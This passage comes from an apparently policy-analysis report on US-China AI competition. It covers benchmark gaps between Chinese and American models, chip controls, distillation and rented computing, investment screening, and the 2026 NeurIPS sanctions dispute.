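On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Other evaluators see a smaller gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed frontier models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

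The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models about two months old. It did worse on the private tests that CAISI included, which developers could not prepare for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap is steady. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and private tests better measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

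Estimates of China's position in AI also depend on when they are made. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world just after its release in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A single measurement is therefore weak evidence of the trend, and describing the gap as "effectively closed" was too strong.

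### How much limited computing explains

Chinese developers trail by much less than one might expect from the shortage of chips. One explanation is efficiency. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called hardware controls futile after Tencent trained a leading open model on H20s. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each input, lower-precision numbers that need less memory, and software that splits the model across many chips. More recently, Zhipu (Z.AI) said that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 could match models three or four times as large.

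These results show that a threshold based on chip speed poorly predicts what a skilled team can train, but they do not show that chips no longer matter. The H20 was an American chip that China could still buy, and it had more memory than the standard H100. American developers can also adopt most of the same techniques and run them on far more hardware. Efficiency narrows the gap between Chinese and American developers only if Chinese developers improve faster or keep their methods to themselves, and many of them publish their models.

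Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, is another explanation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. If distillation helped any of these companies, the gap in models understates how far behind they would be with only their own computing.

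Renting computing power offset the controls more directly. Moonshot rents it to train its models and prefers foreign providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use foreign data centres for large-scale training, citing delays in sending data, but that now looks wrong. A person familiar with Moonshot said that if it lost all its foreign computing power, the time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, because capacity in China could not fill the gap. This forecast comes from a company with an interest in how the rule turns out, but it fits the hardware estimates.

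The November 2026 rule may provide the best test so far of whether limited computing holds Chinese developers back, because it affects some more than others. Analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's processors (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). If limited computing does hold developers back, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than Zhipu and DeepSeek once existing services need licences in February 2027.

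Even that comparison is flawed, because American companies are making distillation harder at the same time. Zhipu's next flagship was already late in November, partly for that reason. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to affect smaller updates first and the loss of rented chips to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Comparing smaller updates with flagship releases could therefore help separate the two causes, but with so few companies the result would still be uncertain.

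The evidence so far suggests that the controls have made large training runs scarcer and more expensive in China, but that efficiency gains, distillation, smuggling and rented computing power have kept the delay in finished models to months. How long the delay stays this short depends mostly on access to rented computing power and on Chinese memory production.

### Investment screening

The effects of screening are harder to measure, because the most important deals may never be proposed. The low number of Chinese filings with CFIUS may reflect deterrence, unreported deals or the Chinese government's own limits on investment abroad, and the count does not distinguish between these causes. A count of share purchases would also miss orders like the one that stopped Manchester's licence.

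Britain's 2021 investment screening law is more promising to study because it made filing compulsory in some sectors and not in others. A researcher could compare foreign purchases in the two groups before and after the law took effect. But the government chose sectors such as AI because they were sensitive, and investors became much more interested in AI in the same years. A rise in AI deals due to that interest could hide a deterrent effect of the law.

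For start-ups, the important outcome is total funding, because domestic investors may replace foreign ones. Manus's new funding is a single case, and the official counts of filings, conditions and blocked deals do not measure lost funding.

### Research and the NeurIPS dispute

American export rules mostly do not restrict open research, even when an institution on the Entity List takes part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the list since March 2025. An American can still write a paper with its staff, but may need a licence to send them equipment or unpublished technology. Many universities may avoid such partners anyway, to be safe.

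A fall in joint papers could have causes other than the listing, because visa policy, the pandemic and political tension have also affected travel and collaboration between the two countries. To isolate the listing's effect, researchers would have to compare the academy's joint papers and staff moves with those of similar Chinese institutes that are not listed. The comparison is still early, because work on many papers published in 2025 began before the listing.

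The effect on conferences is better documented. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covered more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The change effectively shut out companies such as Huawei and SMIC, The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports.

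The China Computer Federation objected on 25 March and asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or help with the conference (Caixin Global, 2026). The larger China Association for Science and Technology then condemned the policy as political (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). It said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). Some researchers elsewhere also refused to review papers.

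NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March, apologised, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes the abandoned policy as an expansion of earlier, narrower restrictions. NeurIPS therefore restricted authors from a wider group of institutions for four days. It still excludes institutions on the narrower Treasury list. An institution on the Entity List is not automatically on the Treasury list, so the corrected policy does not exclude the Beijing Academy for being on the Entity List.

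The dispute shows that an organisation can easily go further than the law requires when it confuses one American list with another. The dispute's lasting effect on participation is unknown. The conference was due to meet in Sydney in December 2026, and a drop in Chinese papers there could reflect the Chinese association's penalties as much as the American sanctions.
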